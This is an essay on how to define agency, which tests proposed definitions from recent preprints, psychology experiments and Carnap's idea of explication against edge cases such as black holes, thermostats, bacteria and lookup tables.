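A rock fails Ngo's definition because nothing in it compares courses of action. A black hole fails too, but an astronaut who fell into a very large one could keep making plans for a while after crossing the horizon, and the hole would then contain a system that plans. To exclude the hole, the definition has to require that the planning controls what the whole system does. The hole doesn't meet that requirement, because no plan made behind the horizon can affect anything outside.

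Quickly excluding these cases is weak evidence for a definition. The definition "an agent has a brain" also excludes the rock and the black hole and keeps the dog, but it only lists a feature of familiar agents. Planning is a better candidate for explaining agency because it accounts for abilities that other definitions treat separately. For example, a sheepdog that can predict where the sheep will run can choose another path when something blocks the first, and it would act differently if sheep started to follow dogs.

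"Planning", "abstraction" and "goal" are almost as hard to define as "agent". Three recent papers, all posted as preprints without peer review, try to specify more exactly what an agent must have internally.

### Three classes of information processing

Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, argue that behaviour alone is a poor guide to agency, since the best poker player can lose with bad cards. They sort systems by how they turn an input, I, into an output, R, with some random noise, ε:

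- *Class I*: R(t) = α(t) × I(t) + ε(t). The system multiplies the input by a factor that doesn't depend on the input. It has no memory, and apart from the noise, anyone who knows the factor can work back from output to input.
- *Class II*: R(t) = T[I(t)] + ε(t). The rule T can reshape the input irreversibly and can draw on a memory of past inputs, but the rule stays the same.
- *Class III*: R_t = T_t[I_t] + ε_t, where T_{t+1} = G(T_t, R_t). Each output helps to determine the rule for the next input.

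Kagan and colleagues propose that being in Class III is necessary for agency, but not that it is sufficient. They illustrate the classes with three simulated devices. The second is a memristor, an electrical component whose resistance depends on the voltages it has received. The third is a memristor that also adjusts its own sensitivity and baseline, using slow averages of its recent activity.

| Simulated device | Class | Plot of output against input | Sensitivity as the input speeds up | Delay between input and output |
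|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat switch | I | two fixed lines | constant | none |
| Memristor | II | a loop that repeats | settles to a constant | small and steady |
| Adaptive memristor | III | a loop that drifts | changes, with a clear rise | grows |

The practical advantage of these tests is that the tester only has to feed in a signal and record the output. To measure sensitivity, for example, Kagan and colleagues raised the input frequency from 0.1 to 10 cycles per second and fitted a straight line to each four-second stretch of data.

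The simulated thermostat is less convincing because its switch follows a fixed rhythm whatever the input does, like a timer. A real thermostat that turns on at 19° and off at 21° has a simple memory, because its output at 20° depends on which of those temperatures the room last reached, and this puts it in Class II. Kagan and colleagues list "classical on/off thermostats" in Class I and "Bang Bang thermostats" in Class II, although these are two names for the same kind of control. In either class, the thermostat is below Class III and so isn't an agent.

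The black hole does better than the thermostat. A black hole at rest in uniform gas captures gas at a rate proportional to the square of its mass. If I is the density of the gas and R the amount captured in each period, then

R_t = k × M_t² × I_t and M_{t+1} = M_t + R_t,

where k is a constant. A hole that has grown by 10% captures 21% more from the same gas, so each output changes how the hole responds to the next input, as Class III requires. A torch with a weak battery does the same, since every flash drains the battery and dims the next one.

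A defender could say that the law of gravity never changes and that the hole's mass is just a memory, which would put the hole in Class II. Kagan and colleagues use this argument to keep the ordinary memristor in Class II. But the adaptive memristor also obeys fixed equations if the tester counts its sensitivity and baseline as memory. A tester can move anything in Class III to Class II this way, so a system's class depends on which quantities the tester treats as part of the rule. This is awkward for Kagan and colleagues, who reject Abel's claim that agency depends on a frame on the grounds that such dependence would make agency "a property of perspective".

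The black hole is consistent with the proposal, since things that aren't agents can also meet a necessary condition. But it shows that a definition of agency would need substantial further conditions.

### Appraising what matters

Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, sets out a fuller list. Ferreira is writing mainly about AI assistants that stay with a person all day, and the theory comes with no experiments. It requires five elements, each present at least in part:

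- *Perception* supplies evidence about the situation.
- *Intent* holds the system's commitments.
- *Affective-conative inference* works out what matters now, and why, in the light of those commitments. Ferreira doesn't mean that the system has feelings.
- *Constraint* limits what the system may do.
- *Feedback* revises the other elements after the system sees what happened.

Suppose an assistant notices a critical warning from its user's work, a burst of family messages about a school event, and a health alert because the user hasn't moved for hours. The warning should probably come first. But if the family messages are about a child on the way to hospital, they should come first. The signals don't come ranked, so the assistant has to judge how significant each one is.

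In the formal version, each commitment has a readiness, λ, and the system considers acting on it only when λ exceeds a threshold, ϑ. The threshold generally falls when a matter is urgent and rises when acting would be risky or intrusive. Even when λ exceeds ϑ, the system still chooses among responses, including waiting or doing nothing.

Ferreira holds that a thermostat fails the definition because its threshold is fixed, it doesn't appraise anything, and its response is built in rather than selected. A rock and a black hole fail more simply, because they have no commitments.

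But it is easy to add the elements the thermostat lacks. A heating controller could normally act when the room is 1° too cold, but wait until it is 3° too cold when electricity is expensive and act at 0.5° if a baby is in the house. It could heat the room, wait or send the owner a message. It could also obey a maximum temperature and change its settings when the owner overrides it. This controller seems to have all five elements at least in part, but few people would call it an agent. Ferreira could answer that real appraisal considers the situation as a whole, while the controller applies rules that somebody wrote in advance. But Ferreira deliberately leaves open how a system computes significance, and a long enough list of rules could cover many situations.

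The constraint element causes the opposite problem. Ferreira says that a system's constraints change only through explicit approval, which suits an office assistant but makes no sense for a wolf. If a wolf's fear of fire or respect for its pack counts as a constraint, the wolf meets the requirement, but then "constraint" covers almost anything that limits behaviour.

### A model of the world and a choice between actions

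*Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* requires an agent to be able to build a model of the world that includes its own place in it, use the model to evaluate the likely consequences of different actions, and reliably perform the action with the highest expected utility.

The paper's example is a person deciding whether to walk to campus or take the bus. The chance of rain is 0.8. Exercise is worth 5 and getting wet is worth −10, so walking is worth −5 in the rain and 5 otherwise. The expected utility of walking is

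0.8 × (−5) + 0.2 × 5 = −3,

and the person should take the bus if its expected utility is higher. The paper acknowledges that people rarely calculate like this and sometimes choose badly. An agent needs only the ability to choose well reliably.

These conditions exclude the rock, the black hole and the ordinary thermostat. The paper sets aside the broad, metaphorical sense in which thermostats and cells are "agent-like".

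The paper also concludes from these conditions that an agent can't be purely quantum and needs parts that behave classically. To compare two actions, a system has to use the same information twice, once for each imagined future. Ordinary computers copy information freely, but under the no-cloning theorem of quantum mechanics, no process can perfectly copy an arbitrary unknown quantum state. The paper shows that even a quantum system with unlimited copies of the state couldn't reliably pick out and perform the better action. This result isn't obvious from looking at familiar agents, which suggests that the conditions are more than a list of features such as having a brain.

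### Bacteria, trees and players that don't search

The verdicts in this table come from applying each definition as literally as its wording allows.

| Case | Class III | Five elements | Three conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock on a flat beach | no | no | no |
| On/off thermostat | no | no | no |
| Black hole | depends on what counts as the rule | no | no |
| Bacterium | yes | unclear | no |
| Tree | yes | unclear | no |
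| Go network that doesn't search | no | unclear | unclear |
| Lookup table | no | unclear | no |
| Dog | yes | yes, if habits count as constraints | probably |

A bacterium such as *E. coli* compares the amount of food around it now with the amount a few seconds ago, and it keeps swimming in the same direction for longer if the amount has increased. It also adjusts the sensitivity of its receptors, which puts it in Class III. But as far as anyone knows, it never represents two possible actions and compares their results, so it fails the three conditions. A defender of the definition can accept this result without much difficulty, because although many biologists call bacteria agents, a bacterium isn't as safe a positive control as a dog.

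One of Flint's readers argued that a tree must model its surroundings to some extent, because its branches grow towards light, its roots grow towards water, and it drops its leaves as if it predicted the winter. However, some trees near street lamps keep their leaves longer than others of the same species. This suggests that trees follow a rule for responding to light that usually works, without comparing what would happen if they kept or dropped their leaves.

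Game-playing programs are harder to rule out as agents. AlphaGo's network can play Go well by reacting to the board, and it is an agent under a definition based on the shortest description of its play. If planning means searching through possible moves, the network doesn't plan. Its weights are also fixed after training, so it isn't in Class III.

One reply is that the planning happened earlier. *Beren's Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation* distinguishes direct optimizers, which work out the best response when a problem arrives, from amortized optimizers, which apply a function they have already learned. It treats the two as ends of a spectrum, with people in between. On this view, the network uses the results of a search done during training. But if only the search counts as agency, the trained network is no more an agent than the frozen policy in the mouse's task.

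Another reply is that the network does plan, although nobody programmed it to. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* argues that a large enough network, trained on complex enough data, is likely to develop an internal structure that models the effects of different choices. It cites a 2025 proof by Richens and colleagues that any system able to carry out long, goal-directed tasks in complex environments must in effect contain an accurate predictive model. There is also some direct evidence from chess, where Erik Jenner and colleagues found signs in 2024 that the network in Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess program, represents good moves further ahead in the game. This reply may well be right, but it means that deciding whether a network meets the definition depends on research that nobody has done for most networks.

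### The lookup table

The hardest test case for these definitions is a lookup table that lists every situation a planner could face and the action the planner would choose in each. A machine that only finds the right row and performs the action would behave exactly like the planner without ever planning. The philosopher Ned Block used a similar machine in 1981 to argue that behaviour can't establish intelligence. His machine stored sensible replies for every possible conversation of a limited length.

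*Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* replies that such tables are impractical in a complex environment. A planner that considers ten yes-or-no facts each morning needs only 1,024 rows. If its choice can depend on every such fact from the past 30 days, the table needs 2³⁰⁰ rows, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. With a smaller table, the planner would have to guess in situations the table didn't list, perhaps by copying the action from the most similar row, and would often guess badly.

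This explains why nobody will meet the full table, but it doesn't settle whether the table would be an agent. Definitions that require planning imply that it wouldn't be. A defender can accept that and reply that the planning happened when somebody or something worked out what to put in each row. This answer is reasonable, but it means that two systems could behave identically forever and only one of them would be an agent.

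Smaller tables are also hard to classify. A program might store the average reward that each action has earned in each situation, then choose the action with the highest average. It compares actions when it chooses, as a planner does, but it has no model of how an action leads to a reward. According to the quantum paper, the difference between looking up an answer and modelling the world is a matter of degree in ordinary, classical systems.

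### Looking inside a thermostat

To apply these definitions, a tester usually has to look inside the system and decide what its parts represent, which is difficult even when the system is a thermostat.

Suppose a thermostat contains a chip with a simple model of the room. The model predicts that over the next ten minutes, the temperature will rise by 1° with the heating on and fall by 0.5° with it off. The chip chooses the setting whose predicted temperature is closer to 20°. At 18°, it predicts 19° with the heating on and 17.5° with it off, so it turns the heating on. At 21°, the predictions are 22° and 20.5°, so it leaves the heating off. The chip has a model, compares the consequences of two actions and picks the better one, so it seems to meet all three conditions.

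The two predictions are equally far from 20° when the room is at 19.75°, so the chip behaves exactly like a switch that turns the heating on below 19.75°. If an engineer replaced the calculation with that one instruction, the heating would behave the same, but the chip would no longer be an agent according to the three conditions.

A defender could require a richer model, since two numbers hardly represent the world or the thermostat's place in it. But there is no obvious threshold for how many facts a model must contain, so this requirement makes agency a matter of degree again.

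The idea of a represented goal is just as easy to apply too broadly. The dial on a thermostat seems to represent a goal, because turning it changes the temperature the room settles at. By the same reasoning, the shape of a valley would represent a goal, because it determines where a ball comes to rest and a bulldozer could change it. The definition could exclude the valley by requiring the system to compare its goal with a measurement or a prediction. The ball makes no such comparison, but the thermostat would still meet the requirement because it compares its setting with the room's temperature.

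A tester can learn more by changing one part of the supposed model and seeing how many decisions change. If the walker's model were changed to predict that rain doesn't wet books, the walker might choose differently on every rainy morning, while changing one row of a lookup table would change only one decision. In the chip, changing the predicted effect of heating from 1° to 2° would move the switching point from 19.75° to 19.25°. The simple switch has no such number to change. If the chip also measured what its heater did and corrected the model, it could cope with a heater that cooled the room, and the tester could see the difference without opening the case.

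## Deciding whether the definition or the intuition is at fault

A definition based on planning counts a thermostat with a predictive chip as an agent, but not a simple switch that behaves identically. Someone who finds this absurd can reject the definition, or can decide that their intuition about agency was never reliable enough to test it. The commenter who proposed the black hole test left both options open for black holes, and added that black holes might really be agents of a special kind. Each response has some merit, and different evidence bears on each.

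### The case against the definition

People disagree about whether thermostats are agents, but almost everyone agrees that rocks are not. That agreement fixes what we mean by "agent". Someone who defines agents as things with mass has changed the subject from agency to mass, and has not shown that rocks are agents.

Probability theory shows how much a firm judgement can do. If a definition D implies that rocks are agents, then rocks are agents whenever D is correct, so

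P(D is correct) ≤ P(rocks are agents).

A person who is 99% sure that rocks aren't agents can therefore give D a probability of at most 1%, however elegant it is. If D includes thermostats instead, a person who is undecided about thermostats can give D a probability of up to 50%, which is a much weaker constraint. The strength of a counterexample depends on how sure the person is of the judgement behind it. The inequality doesn't determine which probability should change, so someone with strong independent reasons to believe D could become less sure that rocks aren't agents. But no definition of agency has yet had the kind of success that would justify this.

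A second argument is that a term that covers everything sorts nothing. If a share p of all systems are agents, learning whether a particular system is one gives, on average,

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits of information.

This is 1 bit if half of all systems are agents, 0.08 bits if 99% are, and zero if they all are.

The objection that a term is empty if it applies to everything holds only for yes-or-no terms. Every object has a temperature, but the word is still useful because temperatures differ. A theorist who thinks agency comes in degrees can likewise give a rock a tiny amount of it without making the term empty, as long as the theory ranks objects sensibly.

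Theorists also tend to share the ordinary judgement. Flint, for example, treated the galaxy with a black hole as a problem for using *The ground of optimization* to define agency.

### Seeing agents in moving triangles

The best-known evidence against trusting intuition comes from a psychology study, Heider and Simmel's *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior* (1944). They made a film of about two and a half minutes in which a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move in and around a rectangle, part of which opens and closes like a door. To animate the shapes, they moved cardboard cutouts a short distance between exposures. They showed the film twice to each of three groups of undergraduate women, 114 in all.

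| Group | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 34 women | Write down what happened | 33 described living beings, and 19 told a connected story |
| 36 women | Interpret the movements as the actions of people, then answer ten questions | All did so; 35 called the large triangle aggressive, mean or something similar, and 18 had two men fighting over a woman |
| 44 women, who saw the film in reverse | Say what kind of person each shape was, and tell the story | 42 described human actions, but their stories varied much more |

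Only the first group's answers show what people see without prompting, because the instructions or questions for the other two groups already treated the shapes as people. With 34 people, the true share among similar students could plausibly be as low as 85%, which would still be a large majority. Even the one exception, who wrote about a "solid triangle" and a "rectangle", ended up calling the large triangle "he". A more serious limitation is that all three groups saw the same film, which many later researchers have also used, according to *Attributing Social Meaning to Animated Shapes*.

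The study shows that movement alone can make people describe something as an agent, but not that they believe it is one. The students would presumably have said no if asked whether cardboard can be jealous, just as people who follow the plot of a cartoon know that drawings don't want anything. The students were also partly right, because somebody did plan the movements. Their mistake, if they made one, was about which system had the goals.

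Heider and Simmel themselves used words such as "fight" and "chases" to describe the scenes, because a purely geometrical description would have been too complicated. A definition like that of Orseau and colleagues, which is based on the shortest description of what a system does, might therefore count the large triangle as an agent too. The definition would then have the same weakness as the intuition, so it couldn't be used to correct it.

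The study is also weak evidence that people are wrong to deny that black holes are agents, because it shows people seeing too many agents. Suppose people correctly identify 99% of agents, but also call 60% of other things agents. Given 100 agents and 100 other things, they would deny that 1 agent and 40 other things are agents, so their denials would be correct about 98% of the time. These numbers are invented, but they show that a bias towards seeing agency makes a denial more trustworthy.

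The calculation depends on unusual agents triggering the intuition as often as familiar ones, which they may not. A bean shoot looks inert at a glance, but in a time-lapse film it seems to search for its pole. A black hole doesn't turn, hesitate or chase anything at a speed people can watch, so they might not see it as an agent even if it is one.

### Withdrawing agency after learning the mechanism

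Intuition can also err by excluding too much. A commenter on LessWrong argued that most natural notions of agency should include thermostats, because thermostats change the world in response to inputs. The commenter thought people resist this because they understand how a thermostat works and reserve "real" agency for things too complicated to understand easily.

If people judge this way, they are making a mistake, because agency would then depend on what observers know, as in the case of stones before Newton. The nematode worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has 302 neurons in its most common form, and biologists have mapped how they connect. If biologists could one day predict the worm's every movement from this map, the worm would still find food and avoid poison exactly as it does now.

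But learning how a system works can be a good reason to change a verdict about it when the mechanism reveals how the system would behave in untested situations. The French naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre studied digger wasps that leave a paralysed cricket at the entrance to their burrow, go in to inspect it, and come out to fetch the cricket. When Fabre moved the cricket a short distance away, the wasp brought it back to the entrance and inspected the burrow again. He reported doing this forty times with the same wasp, which never took the cricket straight in. Anyone who had credited the wasp with foresight would have had good reason to reconsider. Wasps from another colony stopped making the extra inspection after a few moves, though retellings often omit this.

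A commenter on the same forum compared a bacterium with a bubble, which tests whether anything beyond familiarity separates a living agent from a physical process. A bacterium in sugary water bobs about in all directions, drifts towards more sugar, and grows and divides on the way. A bubble of vapour in a pot of boiling water does the same, except that it drifts upwards. The commenter asked what the internal difference was, and elsewhere conjectured that the two are not qualitatively different.

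One reply was that some bacteria repeatedly measure the sugar around them and correct their course. In 1969 the biochemist Julius Adler reported that *E. coli* swims towards certain chemicals that it can hardly use as food, so an experimenter can use its receptors to lead it to the wrong place. A bubble can't be misled in this way. It rises because the pressure below it is greater than the pressure above it, and no separate measurement is involved that could be wrong.

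The ordinary judgement that a bacterium is closer to an agent than a bubble is defensible because a bacterium, unlike a bubble, can be misled, not because it is alive. But a warm lamp can mislead a thermostat too, so people who defend their intuition this way have to accept that thermostats share an important feature with bacteria.

Some specialists doubt that ordinary intuitions should count at all in deciding whether bacteria are agents. Quanta Magazine's *Is Life Just Different?* (2026), an essay on agency in biology, reports the philosopher James DiFrisco's view that the word "agency" gets its meaning from how people talk about one another's intentions, beliefs and deliberation. It is unclear how to apply the word to things that have none of these. If DiFrisco is right, a person who feels sure whether a bacterium or a black hole is an agent is using the word outside the conditions in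 which they learned it.

The biologist Sonia Sultan and colleagues define agency as a living system's capacity to take part in its own persistence and function by regulating its structures and activities. Sultan says this implies neither consciousness nor intention. Because the definition applies only to living systems, it excludes black holes and can't help decide whether anything non-living should count as an agent.

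### Accepting the black hole

The boldest response is to keep the definition and accept whatever it classifies as an agent. One participant in the 2020 discussion came close to this, seeing life, black holes and AI systems as competing forces that each try to control the future. To this participant, turning on an AI felt like adding a new force to the game, unlike building a chair or an aeroplane.

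Judged by influence, black holes have a strong claim to be agents. The last ordinary stars should burn out in about 10¹⁴ years, while the largest black holes could last for about 10¹⁰⁰ years. Black holes at the centres of some galaxies already produce jets that heat the surrounding gas and seem to slow the formation of new stars. If agents are whatever shapes the future most, counting people but not black holes looks parochial.

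But influencing something is different from trying to control it. When gas falls quickly towards a black hole, it forms a disk so bright that its light pushes other gas away. This usually limits the hole to doubling its mass about every 35 million years. Something trying to grow would have a reason to avoid this, for example by taking in gas in a way that produced less light, but the hole's growth just slows down. Competing agents also usually respond to each other. A black hole would not respond if a civilization moved all the gas out of its reach.

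A black hole can count as an agent under a wider definition that doesn't require any such attempt. Barzegar, Margoni and Oriti, in *A minimalist account of agency in physics*, define an agent as an information-processing system that models its surroundings and uses the model in later interactions. They count sorting inputs into categories as modelling. They think a system of four electrons can have the required structure. In principle, even a single electron could qualify if it could categorize its environment using its position and spin.

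By this standard, a black hole seems to have a reasonable claim to agency. Its mass, charge and spin change with everything that falls in, and they determine how it affects whatever comes next. It arguably adds up its inputs rather than sorting them into categories, but it is hard to see why an electron would do better.

Barzegar and colleagues also distinguish levels of agency, which rise from simple categorization to systems with feedback loops between their models, then to systems that take account of patterns stored from the past, and finally to systems that simulate possible futures. This ordering places a dog well above an electron. The wide definition is therefore harmless as long as nobody infers from the word "agent" alone that an electron will look for another route when something blocks its first.

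Babcock and McShea, in *Agency as Internal Control*, accept part of the surprising verdict and reject the rest. They hold that a system is goal-directed if it tends to find a path from many starting points and return to it after a disturbance. They also think a larger structure, which they call a field, guides such a system. For a dung beetle rolling its ball away from a dung pile, the field is polarized light in the sky, and beetles lose their way when small caps block their view of it. They count a rock falling down a well as minimally goal-directed because the Earth's gravity guides it to the bottom.

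To be an agent, a system must contain the fields that guide it. Babcock and McShea compare a swimmer in a rip current with one who swims away from the shore to escape noisy children. Both move steadily out to sea, but only the second swimmer's own wants direct the movement. The rock is like the first swimmer. *E. coli* controls its own flagellum, the whip-like tail that propels it, and so is an agent to some degree.

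This response keeps the definition of goal-directedness by dropping the assumption that everything with a goal is an agent. The drawback is small, because calling a rock "minimally goal-directed" sounds odd but doesn't lead anyone to expect much of it.

Evidence can also add to the list of agents. In 2000, Toshiyuki Nakagaki and colleagues let a slime mould, which has no neurons, spread through a maze with food at two points. It withdrew from the dead ends and kept a single tube along the shortest route. Treating the slime mould as something that solves problems suggested further experiments that it could have failed. Calling a black hole an agent hasn't yet suggested anything to look for beyond what general relativity already predicts. Until it does, the third reading is more a proposal about how to use the word "agent" than a discovery about black holes.

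### How far the judgements vary

Textbooks don't settle which things are agents. David Poole and Alan Mackworth, in *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, define an agent as something that acts in an environment. The *Agents* section of the first edition lists a person, a robot, a dog, a worm, the wind, gravity, a lamp and a trading program as examples. Another wording from the textbook, which the programmer Willison (2025) quotes, includes thermostats, aeroplanes, companies and countries but not wind or gravity. Both passages give the same short definition, so the different examples don't show that Poole and Mackworth changed their minds about gravity.

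They come closer to the ordinary sense of "agent" by defining *purposive* agents, which prefer some states of the world to others and act to achieve them. All other agents together make up "nature", which presumably includes black holes. The black hole test should therefore be applied to their definition of a purposive agent. They add that treating something as purposive is a modelling assumption, and that for some applications it may be enough to model a dog as non-purposive.

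One person's judgements can also be hard to fit under one rule. In the discussion around *We are confused about agency*, someone posted a numbered list of twenty cases and asked which were agents. The table gives most of one reader's answers.

| Answer | Cases |
|---|---|
| Yes | a rocket that steers by continually updated estimates of its position, a nematode worm, an ant swarm, a dog, a person, Amazon, a robot arm, the language model Claude, AIXI (a theoretical ideal learner) |
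| Yes, if its software is any good | a humanoid robot |
| A very weak agent, or not one | a thermostat |
| Sometimes useful to think of it as one | the United Kingdom |
| Rarely or never useful to think of it as one | the membrane of an *E. coli* bacterium, all of humanity over the last thousand years |
| No | evolution by natural selection |

The rocket and the thermostat both use a sensor to correct errors, but the reader was much more confident that the rocket is an agent. The reader also counted a company as an agent, but a country only sometimes. There may be good reasons for these differences. For example, the rocket keeps a running estimate of where it is, and the thermostat doesn't. The reader also moved from asking whether something *is* an agent to asking whether it is *useful* to treat it as one, and the answers can differ.

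### Agents as a cluster

The same reader explained the answers by describing agents as an empirical cluster. Its members share properties such as learning and planning to steer towards narrow targets, but it has no natural sharp edge. The reader preferred discussing the agent-like properties of particular systems, especially those that matter for safety, to classifying edge cases. In an interview with Quanta Magazine, the neuroscientist Kevin Mitchell was similarly wary of definitions that treat agency as all-or-none.

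On this view, a surprising verdict on a thermostat shows very little. Any precise line through a cluster puts some cases just inside and others just outside, and at least one of them will probably look odd.

Even if agency has no sharp boundary, a definition of it can still misclassify things. "Tall" has no sharp boundary either, but a definition by which a man of 1.5 metres is tall and a man of 2 metres isn't is wrong. Suppose agents tend to have five features: they sense their surroundings, learn, plan, maintain themselves, and reach the same end by different means. A dog has all five, at least roughly. A bacterium has two or three, a thermostat one, and a rock or a black hole none. If the cut-off could reasonably be anywhere from two features to four, the bacterium's status is unsettled. The rock and the black hole fall below every cut-off in that range, so a definition that includes them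 still has a problem.

The cluster view also helps to explain why intuition works well for animals. Natural selection has usually produced these features together, so a person who notices one can guess at the others. Companies, robots and natural selection itself have some of these features without others, so calling them "agents" is less informative than listing the features they have.

### Whether a theory is missing

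A cluster can be a sign that researchers haven't yet found what unites its members. A commenter on *We are confused about agency* argued that the anomalies and limitations of expected utility theory suggest that a much better theory remains to be found. The commenter compared this to physics before Einstein, when physicists had many accurate equations that used space and time but still needed new concepts.

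The post's author replied that expected utility works quite well for ideal agents, but saw no reason to expect an equally clean theory for agents with limited time and memory. The commenter answered that any correct theory of limited agents should turn into a theory of ideal agents as the limits disappear. The author agreed that such a theory would have to do this, but pointed out that this doesn't show that one exists. The author is right, though the failure of the commenter's argument isn't evidence that no such theory exists.

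The author thinks that agency resembles life, which takes many forms through many mechanisms but has some shared principles and hard limits. Another commenter accepts the comparison but draws the opposite conclusion, noting that biologists before Darwin knew a great deal about species and, after Linnaeus, had a system for classifying them, but lacked the idea that explained the arrangement. Even in 1900, they didn't know that genes switch one another on and off in networks. The author suspects that today's understanding of agency is more formal and unified than biology was in 1800, but isn't sure about the history.

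Definitions of life run into counterexamples much as definitions of agency do. A definition based on reproduction excludes mules, and one based on taking in material, using energy and growing includes fire. In 2002, the philosopher Carol Cleland and the planetary scientist Christopher Chyba compared the search for a definition of life with trying to define water before anyone knew about molecules. A scholar then could only have listed properties, such as being clear, liquid and good at dissolving things. Nitric acid has these properties, and alchemists called it *aqua fortis*, or "strong water", while ice isn't liquid. Arguing over such cases would not have revealed that water is H₂O. Once chemists knew this, they could confidently count ice as water and exclude nitric acid.

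If agency is like water, a black hole might be an agent despite not looking like one, as ice is water, or it might only resemble an agent, as nitric acid resembles water. Researchers would need a theory to find out which. That theory would still have to preserve some intuitive judgements. A theory on which no lake or well contained water would be about some other substance, and a theory of agency that excludes dogs and people would likewise be about something other than agency.

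The comparison with water may fail because all water has the same molecular structure, while a dog, a company and a slime mould may have no such hidden structure in common. If they don't, no theory will replace the cluster with a sharp boundary.

### When a counterexample should count

A counterexample threatens some definitions more than others, depending on their purpose. A definition meant to describe what "agent" already means must fit firm ordinary judgements, and the inequality between probabilities applies to it directly. Someone who proposes a theory of what agents have in common can reasonably ask for patience over unfamiliar cases, as Cleland and Chyba would, but not over familiar ones such as dogs and people.

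A definition can also be a deliberate replacement for a loose concept. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap called this *explication*, and in *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950) he gave four requirements for it:

- *Similarity*: in most cases where people have used the old concept, they can use the new one instead.
- *Exactness*: explicit rules govern its use.
- *Fruitfulness*: it allows researchers to state many general laws or theorems.
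- *Simplicity*: it is as simple as the other three requirements allow.

Carnap's example was the word "fish". People once used it for whales too, but zoologists adopted a narrower concept that excludes them. The new concept is less similar to the old one but supports many more generalizations, because its members are likely to share far more than the ability to live in water.

Carnap held that an explication isn't true or false, only more or less satisfactory. Counting a single black hole as an agent therefore can't refute a definition of agency. It makes the definition less similar to the ordinary concept, and the definition has to make up for that by being fruitful. Exactness isn't enough, since "an agent is anything heavier than a kilogram" is exact too. A definition that included black holes would make up for the lost similarity if it led to theorems that held for dogs, companies and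 black holes alike, and if people could learn something new about each of them from those theorems.

A tester who gets a surprising verdict can therefore begin by asking what the definition is for. In 1993 a team led by the astronomer Carl Sagan used the *Galileo* spacecraft's observations of Earth to check which signs of life a probe could detect, and concluded that there is life on Earth. A team searching other planets for agents in the same way would want a wide definition, because missing a civilization would be worse than following up a false alarm, and astronomers could quickly rule out a black hole. A court deciding who is responsible for an injury needs a much narrower definition. Some purposes may not require one at all. DiFrisco and the philosopher Richard Gawne argued in 2025 that agency in biology is "a concept without a research program", because it either renames something biologists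 already study or appeals to a power that explains nothing.

The tester should then check whether the verdict changes when the system's boundary does. Babcock and McShea's verdict on the falling rock depends on this boundary. The field that guides the rock is outside the rock, but a system made up of the Earth and the rock contains both the field and the rock, and so seems to direct itself a little. A tester who objected that the definition makes the Earth an agent would have found a problem with how to draw boundaries, and changing the rest of the definition wouldn't solve it.

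If the verdict is stable and matters for the purpose, the remaining question is which false negatives a repair would introduce. Suppose a definition counts anything that returns to a target after a push. It then includes a ball in a valley, a thermostat and a black hole, whose shape settles back after a disturbance. The table compares four possible additions to this definition.

| Added requirement | What it removes | What it leaves in | Agents it loses |
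|---|---|---|---|
| It isn't an astronomical object | black hole | ball, thermostat | none on Earth |
| It is alive | black hole, ball, thermostat | plants, bacteria | robots and companies, if they are agents |
| Nobody can explain how it works | ball, thermostat, and the black hole's return to shape | anything mysterious | the nematode, once biologists can explain it |
| It has a sensor that a tester can mislead | black hole, ball | thermostat, bacterium | few, if any, familiar ones |

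The first addition is easy to make, but it is as arbitrary as adding "with broad nails" to the definition of man, and the ball shows that it doesn't fix the problem. Requiring a sensor is the best of the four because it excludes the ball and the black hole for the same reason and keeps the dog. It also keeps the thermostat. An engineer who wants to find the part that controls the heating can accept that, but a court deciding who is to blame for a burst pipe would need a further condition.
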